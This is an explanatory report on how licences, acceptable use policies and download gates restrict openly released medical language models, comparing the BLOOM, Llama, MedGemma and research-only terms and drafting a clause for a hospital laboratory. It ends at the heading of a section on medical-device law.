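# Usage licences and access restrictions as safeguards for openly released medical language models

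## What the release of a medical model hands over, and what a licence can restrict

Medical language models are AI systems that work with text about health, for example to summarise clinical notes, answer patients' questions or suggest diagnoses. Hospitals, universities and companies build them, and many publish the model for anyone to download. Outside researchers can test it, and hospitals that could not afford to train their own can adapt it. But people can also use it on patients in ways its developers never tested. Many developers therefore attach conditions to the download, usually a licence that forbids certain uses and sometimes also a form to complete first.

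### Weights, fine-tuning and open-weight release

A hospital laboratory might want a model to draft discharge summaries. Training one from scratch costs far too much, so the laboratory starts with a general-purpose model that a technology company has published. The model has 8 billion weights, which are the numbers it learned in training and which determine how it turns an input into an output. The laboratory changes these weights by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on journal articles, clinical guidelines and some notes from its own wards. (Researchers often call a long round of further training on raw text "continued pretraining" and keep "fine-tuning" for shorter training on a particular task.) Staff check the new model on summaries from their own hospital, are satisfied with the results, and upload the weights to Hugging Face, the main public platform for sharing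 models.

A stranger who downloads the model receives about 16 gigabytes of files, at two bytes per weight, and can run the model on their own computer with no connection to the hospital. The model is called open-weight because outsiders can download its weights, whatever conditions come with them. The laboratory could instead have offered hosted access, keeping the weights on its own server while users sent in text and received answers. It could then have logged requests, blocked some of them and closed the accounts of people who misused the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on AI risks, places these options on a spectrum, from models that outsiders cannot access at all to releases that include weights, code and training data without restriction.

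A laboratory can release a model's weights under an open-source licence or under one with use restrictions, which forbid particular uses, so an open-weight model is not necessarily open-source. Open-source licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT permit any use, and the Open Source Initiative, a non-profit, keeps the list of approved licences. The best-known family of licences with use restrictions is RAIL (Responsible AI License), which lets people share and modify a model if they respect the listed prohibitions. The files are the same under either kind of licence, and nothing in them stops a forbidden use.

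The laboratory may have trained the model to refuse some requests, such as requests for a child's drug dose. This behaviour is also stored in the weights, so anyone who has them can remove it with further training. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

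### Why nobody can recall the weights

Suppose the laboratory discovers after release that its model sometimes omits blood thinners from the medication list. On a hosted service, staff would correct the fault once for every user. With published weights, they can upload a repaired version, delete the old one and post a notice, but they cannot make anyone switch. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that no mechanism exists for rolling back all the copies. People will have stored the files, put them on other sites or built them into products, and the laboratory has no list of who they are.

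The same report judges that removing a model from a hosting platform is still a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, although a motivated person can find a copy elsewhere. Developers therefore have to get the conditions of a release right before the first download, because a stricter licence issued later will not bind people who already hold the model under a permissive one. The terms of Apache 2.0, for example, make the permission it grants irrevocable.

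### The harms at issue

The first concern is advice that goes straight to patients. A start-up might use the laboratory's model in a symptom-checking app, although the laboratory only tested summaries that doctors read. Advice to the public needs a different kind of test. The randomised study *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* gave 1,298 UK adults medical scenarios to handle as if at home. Some had the help of one of three language models, and a control group did not. Each participant chose a course of action on a five-point scale, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and the researchers compared the choice with the answer of three physicians. The study therefore tested people and models together, as they would be in an app. Without such a test, a start-up does not know how its users will describe their symptoms or what they will do with the reply.

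Clinicians can also use a model outside the setting in which it was tested. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial in Kenya that tested a language model in the clinics where it was used. The trial randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 facilities to work with or without the model's assistance and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the assisted group and 2.0% in the other. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.08, so the trial established no benefit, and reviewers found no safety signal. The safety finding applies to one system, used by those officers in those clinics, and is not evidence that a discharge-summary model is safe when a clinic elsewhere downloads it to help with prescribing.

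Automated decisions about care are a third harm. An insurer might use the model to read clinical notes and refuse claims, or a hospital might use it to rank patients on a waiting list, without anyone reviewing individual cases. Adding human review helps less than one would hope, because people tend to trust automated systems too much.

Leakage of patient records is a different kind of problem, because the weights can contain the records. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, fine-tuned models on 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven health system and extracted 3,192 items of protected health information from the models. Later training did not reliably remove memorised text. Up to 87% of what models had memorised during continued pretraining remained after fine-tuning on new medical tasks.

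How much a medical model reveals about a patient depends heavily on what an attacker already knows. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-weight model on 378,035 identifiable notes from 26,948 patients of US family practices. They prompted it to write notes about particular patients, varying the background they supplied, and measured how well the generated notes separated patients with a sensitive diagnosis from those without, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With only public facts such as age, occupation and marital status, the average over six diagnoses was 0.53. With a name, date of birth, last visit date, provider and practice location, roughly what an appointment reminder shows, the average rose to 0.74, with 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV. Results were much weaker for matched patients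 whose notes were not in the training data, so most of the signal came from memorised records rather than guessing.

These numbers are closer to a worst case than to a forecast. Ronaghi and colleagues left names in the notes, chose only patients with at least one sensitive diagnosis, and tested the model before any of the chat training that a deployed product would have. They also found that 36% of the memorised text at the appointment-details level was template wording, which reveals nothing about anyone. They present the result as proof that serious leakage can happen. That is reason enough for the hospital laboratory to decide which notes go into training before it considers a licence. A licence can forbid people to extract records, but only after the records have left the hospital, so the choice of training notes matters more.

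A dishonest billing firm could also use the laboratory's model to commit fraud by writing notes for consultations that never took place. Teaching the model to sound more like a clinician makes it better at writing these false notes.

### The careless deployer and the deliberate abuser

*On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) identifies "negligent or malicious uses" as the concern behind restrictive licences. Negligent uses call for different safeguards from malicious ones.

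The careless deployer means no harm. The start-up with the symptom checker probably never read the model's documentation, or read it and assumed that a disclaimer in the app would be enough. It has a registered name, customers, perhaps an insurer, and good reasons to follow a clear rule. Telling such a firm plainly that the model is untested for patients may deter it from using the model this way. If it doesn't, the laboratory can identify the firm and contact it.

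A deliberate abuser, such as the billing firm, knowingly breaks the rule, and will tick any box on a form and give a false name if asked for a name. A prohibition gives the laboratory grounds for complaint if it ever discovers the abuse, but only keeping the weights from the abuser limits what the abuser can do.

Most of the harm from untested advice, misplaced clinical use and automated decisions is likely to come from careless deployers, whereas fraud is deliberate. Leakage can be accidental or deliberate. A chatbot may reveal part of a record to a user who wasn't looking for it, or an estranged partner with an old appointment reminder may try to extract one. Some firms fall between carelessness and fraud, having read the restriction and decided that nobody will notice a breach. A warning won't deter them, but a credible threat of legal action may, because they have assets to lose.

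### Five instruments and whom they bind

The laboratory can say "not for clinical use" in several ways, which differ in legal effect. In the rough division given by Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, model cards inform, acceptable use policies set norms, and licences bind. The remaining options are contracts and download gates.

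Copyright reserves copying and adaptation to the owner, and a copyright licence permits them on conditions. Someone who breaks those conditions can infringe the copyright without having signed anything, so a licence can in principle be enforced against people who got their copy third-hand. This applies only if copyright protects model weights, which Chae and colleagues consider doubtful.

A contract instead binds only those who agree to it. If a downloader promises the laboratory not to use the model on patients, the laboratory can enforce that promise against the downloader, but not against a colleague who receives the files on a memory stick and has made no such promise. In practice, a single document is often intended as both licence and contract.

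An acceptable use policy is a list of forbidden uses, kept separately from the licence. It is binding only if a licence or contract incorporates it and the user has agreed to those terms, or at least had proper notice of them. Alibaba publishes a usage policy for its Qwen models, but neither the model cards nor the licence terms refer to it, so Chae and colleagues left it out of their count.

A model card is the descriptive page that accompanies a model. Developers can use a warning there to state what they tested and what they advise against, but the warning binds nobody. It may still be the most useful of the five with a careless deployer who reads it.

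A gated download requires users to log in, accept terms, and sometimes wait for approval. The gate controls who can download the files from that address and records who agreed to which terms. The gate itself does not restrict what users do with the files, and it cannot control access to copies posted elsewhere.

Real releases combine these measures, not always coherently. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) releases the weights of a Swiss general-purpose model under Apache 2.0, with a separate acceptable use policy and a download gate that records assent to it. Someone who downloads the model through the gate therefore holds a licence for any use but has also agreed to a list of forbidden uses, while someone who gets the weights from a mirror site has only the licence. Chae and colleagues argue that Apache's broad grant leaves no room for use limits, so a policy added to it is in tension with the licence,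 which may override it. The laboratory would do better to put its prohibition in the licence and repeat it in the gate, the policy and the model card.

### How common restrictions are in medical releases

The best count for medicine is in *Open Foundation Models in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, Abioye and colleagues, 2025), a survey whose current version covers models up to September 2026. It lists 45 models, found by searching papers and preprints, the repositories Hugging Face and GitHub, and major developers' model indexes. Each model had to be presented by its developers as a foundation model or large language model, and had to have a paper or versioned model card to cite. It also had to have a health or biomedical purpose or serve as a base for models that do. Where the code and weights had different licences, the survey recorded the weights' licence.

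| Licence on the weights | Models | Share of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source (Apache 2.0, MIT) | 16 | 35.6% |
| Developer's own terms of use | 8 | 17.8% |
| Community licence with use restrictions | 6 | 13.3% |
| Commercial use forbidden | 4 | 8.9% |
| Commercial use and sharing of modified versions both forbidden | 4 | 8.9% |
| No licence stated | 6 | 13.3% |
| Weights never released, so no licence on them | 1 | 2.2% |

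Nineteen of the 45 models (42.2%) are gated, and 15 (33.3%) are both ungated and under an open-source licence. A reader who assumes that anyone may freely download and use an "open" medical model will therefore be wrong about two-thirds of these models. Gates and restrictive terms usually occur together. Seven of the eight models under their developer's own terms are gated. Prov-GigaPath, a model for microscope images of tissue, is the only gated model with an open-source licence, and its access form adds a research-only condition that its Apache licence lacks.

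The 64.4% of medical models without an open-source licence do not all forbid clinical use. Six of them have no declared licence, and a non-commercial term does not stop a public hospital from using a model on patients. The sample is a list of notable releases rather than a random draw, and six of the eight models under their developer's own terms come from Google. Five of the 45 are general-purpose models, such as Llama 2, but excluding them barely changes the figures: 14 of the remaining 40 have open-source licences (35.0%), 16 are gated (40.0%) and 13 are both ungated and open-source (32.5%).

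Most of the gated models in the survey are for images, speech or drug discovery. Of the 25 models in its text and health-record groups, ten have open-source licences and only four are gated, so a hospital laboratory that gated its language model would still be fairly unusual.

### How common restrictions are across all models

Counts of whole repositories are much larger and less informative about medicine. McDuff and colleagues (2024) found RAIL licences on 41,700 (24.0%) of the 174,163 Hugging Face repositories that had a licence in January 2024. In a follow-up, *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) put the share at 12.1%. Chae and colleagues found an acceptable use policy for 21.2% of the 500 most-downloaded models on 11 January 2026. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) weighted models by downloads and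 found that licences with an acceptable use policy accounted for 9.7% of downloads in 2025, down from 14.5% in 2023.

| Count | Date | Denominator | Share with restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| McDuff and colleagues (2024) | January 2024 | 174,163 licensed repositories | 24.0% RAIL; Llama 2 licence counted separately |
| McDuff and colleagues (2025) | 2025 | Almost 650,000 licensed repositories | 12.1%, all licences with use restrictions |
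| Chae and colleagues | January 2026 | 500 most-downloaded models | 21.2% with an acceptable use policy |
| Longpre and colleagues | 2025 | Downloads, not models | 9.7% under a licence with an acceptable use policy |

Only the first two rows can be compared, and only with care. The 2025 paper counts every licence with use restrictions as RAIL, whereas the 2024 paper counted the 3,566 repositories under the Llama 2 licence separately. Including them raises the earlier share to about 26%, so the fall is, if anything, steeper than the table shows. The number of restricted models still grew, from about 45,000 to somewhat under 80,000. Their share fell because open-source releases grew faster.

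These percentages can change more with the choice of denominator than with any trend. Restricted models make up less than 5% of all 1,704,180 repositories in the 2025 analysis, but more than a million of those repositories had no licence. Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem*, likewise found no declared licence on over a third of the artefacts they examined in the language-model supply chain. Among the 500 most popular models, the share without a licence falls to 15%. Definitions matter just as much. If Chae and colleagues had counted the Qwen models, which make up 19.2% of their sample, as having an acceptable use policy, the share with such a policy would have nearly doubled.

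None of these totals shows how many models forbid clinical use. Image generators account for much of the RAIL figure, because Stable Diffusion came out under such a licence and thousands of adaptations followed. Only three of the seven restrictive licences whose clauses McDuff and colleagues compared in 2024 had a term on medical advice or clinical decisions. A laboratory that chooses a well-known restrictive licence may therefore find that it does not mention patients.

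## Deciding which uses to forbid and writing the clause

The hospital laboratory wants doctors to use its discharge-summary model and researchers to study it, but it does not want a start-up to offer the model to patients. Its licence needs wording that a stranger can apply without asking the laboratory. Existing licences separate permitted from forbidden uses in four ways.

An activity ban forbids everyone from using the model for a particular activity, such as giving medical advice. It applies to a start-up even if its founders mean well, but it also stops a hospital that has tested the model thoroughly and put doctors in charge of it.

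Research-only and non-commercial terms limit what people may use the model for. Research-only terms bar the model from every finished product, including harmful ones the developer never thought of and useful ones patients would have wanted. Non-commercial terms depend on whether a use is commercial, which has little to do with how dangerous it is to patients.

A clause that bans unlicensed or unlawful practice relies on existing law to determine which uses are forbidden. It lets a doctor use the model but not someone posing as a doctor. However, legislators wrote the rules on professional practice for people, and it is often unclear how those rules apply to software.

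An approval condition allows clinical use once a regulator has authorised the product. It suits developers willing to do the testing, but has no effect where regulators require no approval. Medical-device regulators also do not oversee insurers that refuse claims.

### Where the RAIL licences came from

McDuff and colleagues (2024) date the idea of putting use restrictions into AI licences to 2018. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2022) argued for it at length. Companies and institutes had published dozens of ethical guidelines for AI, but nobody could enforce them, and legislation was slow. A developer could use a licence at once. Developers also know the gaps in their own testing and training data, so they can write restrictions that account for them. The main alternative was to withhold models, as OpenAI did when it first released only a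 small version of its language model GPT-2.

BigScience, a collaboration of more than 1,000 volunteer researchers, put the idea into practice with BLOOM, a multilingual language model with 176 billion weights. Its members wrote an ethical charter, a model card and a licence that were meant to work together. *Stronger Together* (2023) explains that the charter set out how people ought to use the model but was not enforceable on its own. The licence turned the charter and the limits in the model card into obligations. According to the paper *BLOOM* (2022), the drafters based the licence's 13 restrictions on the charter and on the intended uses and limitations in the model card. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute adds that they also drew on participants' opinions, scientific evidence and the draft EU AI Act.

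The hospital laboratory can work in the same order. If its model card reports tests only on adults' discharge summaries, read by doctors, the laboratory can first consider restricting use on children's records and use by readers without medical training.

In August 2022 BigScience (2022) published the Open RAIL-M licence, a general version of the BLOOM licence that keeps its medical restriction and that anyone can apply to their own model. The word "open" has caused confusion. The RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, written by the drafters, explains that "open" was meant to make clear that users may redistribute the model, even commercially, as long as they pass on the restrictions. People had kept asking whether they could do this with BLOOM, and they could. "Open" does not mean that the licence is open-source.

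### The ban on medical advice

The BLOOM licence from BigScience (2022) lists its restrictions in an attachment. The twelfth forbids use of the model "To provide medical advice and medical results interpretation". The licence defines neither term. A chatbot that tells a customer which painkiller to take clearly gives medical advice. A tool that suggests diagnoses to a doctor is harder to place, because the doctor is the one who advises the patient. The clause does not specify who receives the advice, and it has no exception for supervised use, research or products that a regulator has approved, so on a literal reading it covers them all. A user could also argue from the word "and" that the clause forbids only doing both things together, so "or" would have been safer.

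BLOOM's licence counts fine-tuning and evaluation as use. A company that fine-tunes the model to sell an advice service may therefore be in breach before any patient sees the product. A researcher who scores the model on old exam questions is probably not in breach, because nobody receives advice.

The eighth restriction, which also matters in medicine, forbids "fully automated decision making that adversely impacts an individual's legal rights". This wording covers an insurer that lets the model refuse claims without human review. If a clerk approves each refusal with a click, the insurer can argue the process is no longer fully automated.

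SK Telecom's *BigScience RAIL Guide*, which the Korean telephone company wrote to help staff comply with the licence, shows how one careful company interprets it. The guide classes automatic approval or denial of loans as prohibited. It places a student chatbot for career and psychological counselling "at the boundary" of medical advice, so an expert must review it. Staff who want to build such a chatbot therefore face a delay and perhaps a refusal, although the licence's drafters may not have considered student counselling.

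The clause suits a model built for medicine even less well. BioMedLM, developed by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) and MosaicML, has 2.7 billion weights and was trained only on biomedical abstracts and papers. Its developers adopted the BLOOM licence. Stanford CRFM's *Model Card for BioMedLM 2.7B* recommends fine-tuning the model to answer questions and reports a score of 50.3% on MedQA, a test of medical exam questions. Answering medical questions is close to giving medical advice. The card quotes the clause and invites people whose use falls under its "letter" but not its "spirit" to get in touch.

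The RAIL Initiative makes the same suggestion to anyone with a harmless use that a restriction covers. In its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, Meta makes a similar offer for its Llama models to researchers, academic institutions and government agencies, and promises to consider requests case by case. Such an invitation is easy to write and can allow a good project to go ahead. But someone has to answer the emails for as long as people use the model, and a private reply doesn't help the next reader with the same question. A hospital that must commit money to a project may also prefer a model whose licence it can understand without asking.

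### Research-only terms

The AI Pubs RAIL, a licence for material that accompanies academic papers, lists specific restrictions but also sets a broader limit by permitting only "Research-use" (McDuff and colleagues, 2024). A developer who chooses such a term does not have to foresee particular harms, because it already excludes the start-up's symptom checker, the billing firm's false notes and the insurer's refusals.

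A research-only term also excludes every clinic, even one that has checked the model on its own patients and has nothing better to use. The hospital laboratory would have to decide what counts as research. If clinicians in a trial act on the model's suggestions, the trial is research, but the participants are also patients receiving care. A term that says only "research use" would allow that trial even if the model were untested. A better term would state whether research may affect anyone's treatment.

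### Bans on unlicensed practice

Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* covers medicine in a clause that applies to all professions. It forbids "the unauthorized or unlicensed practice of any profession" and includes "medical/health" practice among the examples. The policy separately forbids "unlawful or harmful conduct" in providing economic benefits or essential services, and it forbids handling health information without the legally required rights and consents. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* still contains the unlicensed-practice wording.

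Developers who build medical models on Llama take on these terms. The Swiss university EPFL, for example, built Meditron-70B on Llama 2 and released it under Meta's licence. A licensed doctor who used it to choose a treatment would not, on a natural reading, be engaged in unlicensed practice. Yet the *Meditron 70B* model card recommends against deploying the model in medical applications without extensive adaptation and further testing, including randomised controlled trials. The notice on a later version, *Meditron3 8B*, goes further and states that the information is "not intended for clinical decision-making". *Llama3 Med42 70B*, from the Abu Dhabi health company M42, likewise warns against relying on the model for patient care, and is also under a Llama licence. In each case the developer's advice is stricter than the unlicensed-practice clause in the policy, so a user can disregard the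 advice without breaching that clause.

If a clause relies on licensing law, what it forbids also changes whenever that law changes. Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, reports that US states are considering more than 250 bills on AI. Utah has passed a law allowing AI to prescribe some drugs, and California prohibits the use of AI to deny insurance coverage. The National Law Review describes another California measure, AB 489, which prohibits AI systems from suggesting that a user is receiving care from a licensed professional when none is overseeing it. The same chatbot could therefore comply with the Llama policy in one state and breach it in another.

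Even within one state, the answer may be disputed. Utah let Doctronic run a pilot in which a chatbot evaluates patients and recommends prescription renewals for nearly 200 drugs. According to an opinion article in the health news outlet STAT (2026), the state's Medical Licensing Board learned of the pilot only after it had begun and called for its immediate suspension. A developer that relies on the words "unlicensed practice" avoids having to decide such cases, but it cannot tell users in advance what it has forbidden.

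### What Google's terms for MedGemma forbid

MedGemma, Google's family of open-weight models for medical text and images, belongs to a collection called Health AI Developer Foundations (HAI-DEF). Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Terms of Use* (2024) begin by defining "Clinical Use" as "any use in diagnosis or treatment of patients", including in a research study, but they contain no rule on clinical use. The term appears again only in another definition, which lists the kinds of regulatory authorisation a product might need.

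The restrictions are in a later part of Google's terms. Users must not break the law or do anything that could lead a health regulator to treat Google as the manufacturer of a medical device. They must also follow a separate prohibited use policy, which the terms incorporate by reference and which Google can update.

Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans the unlicensed practice of medicine twice, first as an illegal or malicious activity and again as a misleading one. It forbids misleading claims of health expertise and the processing of sensitive personal information without legally required consents. It also forbids "automated decisions in domains that affect material or individual rights or well-being" and gives healthcare and insurance as examples.

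If this last item stood alone, it would cover the insurer that automates its refusals. But Google placed it in a list headed by a ban on content "intended to misinform, misrepresent or mislead", so the insurer could argue that the item does not apply because its refusals were not intended to mislead. Google probably meant to forbid automated decisions whether or not they mislead anyone, and a court might agree. Google could have avoided the argument by giving the item its own heading.

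Press reports describe the licence as stricter than its terms are. The Decoder's *Google unveils MedGemma, an open-source AI model suite for medical applications* reported in 2025 that the licence does not permit direct diagnosis or treatment without regulatory approval. The Decoder's *Google's MedGemma 1.5 brings 3D CT and MRI analysis* repeated in 2026 that such use requires approval as a medical device. The closest condition in the terms is that people who copy or distribute the models must "when applicable, seek" authorisation from the health regulator. This requires them to seek authorisation, not to obtain it, and the law determines whether any is needed. Device law, rather than the licence, may well require approval before a product reaches patients.

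Part of the confusion may come from Google's own announcement, *Next generation medical image interpretation with MedGemma 1.5* (Golden and Mahvar, 2026), which ends with a disclaimer that the models' outputs "are not intended to directly inform clinical diagnosis" or treatment recommendations. The disclaimer describes Google's intention and is not a promise by the user. The announcement also says the models are free for commercial use and cites two adopters approvingly. Qmed Asia used MedGemma to build a chatbot for Malaysia's clinical guidelines, and the country's health ministry finds it practical for "day-to-day clinical decision support". Taiwan's National Health Insurance Administration used MedGemma to extract data from over 30,000 pathology reports for a study of lung cancer surgery. A reader who knew only the disclaimer might think the Malaysian product was forbidden.

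### The case for standard wording

McDuff and colleagues (2024) compared 77 clauses from seven licences, including the AI Pubs RAIL and the licences for BLOOM and Llama 2. Two of the researchers independently coded what each clause restricted, and the analysis reduced the 77 to 22 distinct clauses. Almost all the licences covered discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law. Nearly every clause simply prohibited a use, although a few had caveats.

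McDuff and colleagues' combined medical clause forbids people to provide "medical advice or clinical decisions without accreditation of the system", with exceptions for internal research with independent oversight and for use "with medical professional oversight". They mark the BLOOM licence as having this clause, but its text contains neither exception and does not mention accreditation. A developer who read only the summary would conclude that BLOOM's licence allows supervised clinical tools. They do not mark Llama 2 as having the clause, although its ban on unlicensed medical practice partly overlaps with it.

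A small difference in wording can reverse the effect of other clauses too. BigCode, the project behind the code-writing model StarCoder, adapted BigScience's licence and kept the restriction on fully automated decisions, but added the words "without expressly and intelligibly disclaiming" that a machine created the obligation. On one reading, an insurer could refuse claims automatically as long as it told customers it was doing so.

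McDuff and colleagues also interviewed four developers who had released projects under such licences. One said that licensing was "not our expertise", and another said that people find it difficult to tell licences apart. McDuff and colleagues propose "standardized customization", in which every licence would share a core of identically worded restrictions and developers would add others from a menu arranged by field. They give medicine as an example of a field that needs its own restrictions. They would allow additions because the danger of a fault depends on the setting. A translation system that often gets words wrong is harmless on holiday but dangerous when it translates medical documents.

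The four people interviewed had already chosen these licences, so their answers cannot show what other developers want. McDuff and Contractor also belong to the RAIL Initiative, which promotes the licences. But the argument for a common core does not depend on the interviews. Without a common core, a hospital that uses ten models would have to pay a lawyer to compare ten wordings of nearly the same rule.

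The group later built an online licence generator to test the idea. Each licence contains 10 mandatory clauses, and the user can add any of 15 optional ones. McDuff and colleagues (2025) counted 308 licences created between March 2024 and May 2025, after removing obvious tests. About half had customised clauses, and research-only was the most common type. This suggests some demand, but the total is small compared with the tens of thousands of models on Hugging Face that carry use restrictions. Most developers evidently pick a ready-made licence or inherit one from the model they started with.

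The restrictions people chose in the generator are a poor guide for medicine. Users most often selected restrictions on deception, breaking the law and malware, and least often those on activities that risk death or injury. McDuff and colleagues suggest that people find it hard to imagine a text model injuring anyone. Injury from a medical model is easy to imagine, so the hospital laboratory should start with the clauses those users chose least often.

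### Five uses under five sets of terms

Applying the texts to the same five cases shows their differences most clearly. In the first case, researchers run a model over old pathology reports and tabulate the findings. In the second, a model summarises notes for a doctor, who can also read the originals. In the third, a pharmacy's chatbot answers customers' questions about their medicines, and no pharmacist checks the replies. In the fourth, an insurer's system refuses claims without human review. In the fifth, a company has fine-tuned a model into a triage tool that tells patients how soon they need to be seen. A regulator has approved the tool, and nurses supervise it.

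The table gives a plain reading of each text and the words that decide that reading. The last column applies the combined clause from the study of 77 clauses, because only that clause makes an explicit exception for approval or supervision.

| Use | BLOOM licence | AI Pubs RAIL | Llama 2 policy (Meditron) | HAI-DEF terms (MedGemma) | Combined clause (McDuff and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
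| Retrospective study | Unclear: "medical results interpretation" has no exception for research | Permitted: "Research-use" | Permitted, with the "rights and consents" that the law requires | Permitted, with the "rights, authorizations, and consents" that the law requires | Permitted: no "medical advice or clinical decisions" |
| Note summariser for a clinician | Unclear: a summary may include "medical results interpretation" | Forbidden: routine care is not "Research-use" | Permitted: a licensed doctor is not in "unlicensed practice" | Permitted: same reason, but the developer must "seek" authorisation "when applicable" | Permitted: "medical professional oversight" |
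| Pharmacy chatbot | Forbidden: "medical advice" | Forbidden: not "Research-use" | Unclear: "unlicensed practice" may not cover software | Unclear: same reason | Forbidden: "medical advice" with neither accreditation nor oversight |
| Insurer's automatic denial | Forbidden: "fully automated decision making" | Forbidden: not "Research-use" | Unclear: depends on what is "unlawful or harmful conduct" | Unclear: "automated decisions" appears under misleading content | Unclear: a refusal to pay may not be a "clinical" decision |
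| Approved triage tool | Forbidden: "medical advice" has no exception for approved products | Forbidden: not "Research-use" | Permitted: approved and supervised, so not "unauthorized or unlicensed" | Permitted: the developer did "seek" authorisation | Permitted: "accreditation of the system" |

No use gets the same answer in every column. The triage tool has probably been tested more than any of the others, yet two of the five texts forbid it. The pharmacy chatbot's answers reach patients without anyone checking them, and neither the Llama policy nor the HAI-DEF terms clearly rule it out. A developer who picks one of these licences for its reputation may end up with restrictions nearly opposite to the ones it wanted.

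Small changes to the facts would change several answers. If a pharmacist approved each of the chatbot's replies, the combined clause would permit it, and the Llama policy probably would too. The Llama policy clearly forbids the insurer's system wherever a law such as California's makes its refusals unlawful. If the retrospective study became a trial in which doctors saw the results, the AI Pubs RAIL would still permit it, even though the study would then affect patients.

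The research-only licence is the only one that is clear about every use, because it forbids almost everything. The combined clause does best on the four uses that involve care or research, but a developer would have to define "accreditation", which is not the usual word for what medical-device regulators do. The clause also does not specify how much a professional must do to count as overseeing a tool, so a doctor who signs off 200 replies an hour would arguably qualify.

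### Vague clauses and bad actors

*Behavioural use licensing won't fix the negative impacts of AI*, a reply to Contractor and colleagues, argues that bad actors will ignore licences and that poorly phrased restrictions may discourage beneficial uses. One of Contractor and colleagues' sample clauses forbids spreading "untrustworthy information", and the reply asks who decides what is untrustworthy.

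No clause will stop the billing firm that invents consultations. The lawyer Mitchell (2023), in *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, accepts that some people never read terms or don't care about them, but argues that a credible legal threat deters those who read the terms and know that someone could hold them to account. The start-up with the symptom checker would belong to this second group if its founders read the licence, so a clause can be worth having even if it deters only careless deployers.

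The complaint about vagueness is more serious, because vague wording most hinders the people who take licences seriously. A hospital with a legal department will drop a useful project over a doubtful phrase that a less scrupulous firm will read in its own favour. Drafters can reduce this problem but not remove it. BigCode describes the difficulty as a balance between restrictions that are too generic and ones so narrow that they miss harmful cases. Nobody has shown how the harm these clauses prevent compares with the good work they deter, and McDuff and colleagues (2025) call for more research on whether the licences are effective.

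A narrow, precise clause that a start-up understands on first reading will probably protect more patients than a sweeping one that the start-up can argue does not apply to it.

### A clause for the hospital laboratory

The laboratory could keep a standard licence for general harms such as fraud and harassment and replace its medical term with something like this:

> You must not use the model, or any model derived from it:
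>
> 1. to advise patients or the public about symptoms, diagnosis or treatment;
> 2. to recommend a diagnosis or treatment to a clinician; or
> 3. to refuse, delay or limit care, or payment for care, unless a clinician has first reviewed the patient's own record.
>
> Items 1 and 2 do not apply to a product that a medical-device regulator has authorised for that use in the country concerned.
>
> You may summarise records for clinicians who can see the originals. You may also do research on existing patient records if the results do not affect those patients' care.

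Of the five test cases, the clause permits the retrospective study, the note summariser and the approved triage tool, and forbids the pharmacy chatbot and the automatic insurer. It names the people who receive the advice, which the BLOOM clause does not, and it uses "or" between the items. It deals with the insurer separately, so nobody has to argue about whether a refusal to pay is a clinical decision. A lawyer would still need to adapt it to the country and to the rest of the licence.

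The exception requires that a regulator "has authorised" the product. If it required only whatever approval the law demands, a tool that needs no approval would qualify automatically. STAT's *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* points out that, under new guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), many generative tools offering diagnostic suggestions could reach clinics without FDA vetting. The stricter wording also has a drawback, because a developer may find no regulator willing to review a low-risk tool, which then remains forbidden however good it is.

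The draft also forbids most clinical trials of diagnostic or treatment advice, since clinicians or patients in a trial act on an unapproved model's output. The laboratory may want this restriction for a model it has tested only on summaries. If not, it could exempt trials that a research ethics committee has approved and that have a named clinician responsible for the patients.

The clause will still forbid some good uses, so an invitation like BioMedLM's is worth adding. The laboratory should name an address that somebody reads, promise a reply within a few weeks, and publish each answer without the applicant's name. After a year it would have a list of decided cases to publish beside the clause, and it could settle recurring questions in the next version of the licence.

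## Fitting the terms to medical device law and the EU AI Act

The draft clause for the hospital laboratory exempts products that a medical-device regulator has authorised. Whether a product needs authorisation depends mainly on the use its maker presents it for, which EU law calls its intended purpose and US law its intended use. The licence is one place where a developer states that use, so the term "not for clinical use" can affect the developer's legal position as well as the user's.

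### How intended purpose makes software a medical device

The EU's Medical Device Regulation covers software that its manufacturer intends for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, predicting or treating disease. Evidence of that intention includes the label, the instructions, the sales and promotional material, and the manufacturer's clinical evaluation. According to OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2019-11* (2026), a guide for software companies, whether the regulation covers a company's software depends almost entirely on what the company claims it does, not on how it works. The guide explains an official but not legally binding document from representatives of the member states, the Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2019).

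Manufacturers have to make this judgement themselves, as the Irish regulator, the HPRA, points out in *Qualification and classification of medical devices*. Nobody will check the hospital laboratory's reasoning before the laboratory uploads a model.

US regulations define intended use as the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for a product's labelling. The FDA can infer that intent from their statements, the product's design and the way they distribute it.

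Under both systems, the same weights can be part of a medical device in one product and not in another. A general chatbot is not a device merely because it can answer a question about chest pain, but a start-up that sells the same model as a heart-attack checker has made a medical device. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by a consultancy that helps firms through FDA review, quotes the agency's principle that it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices".

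### Which decision support the FDA leaves alone

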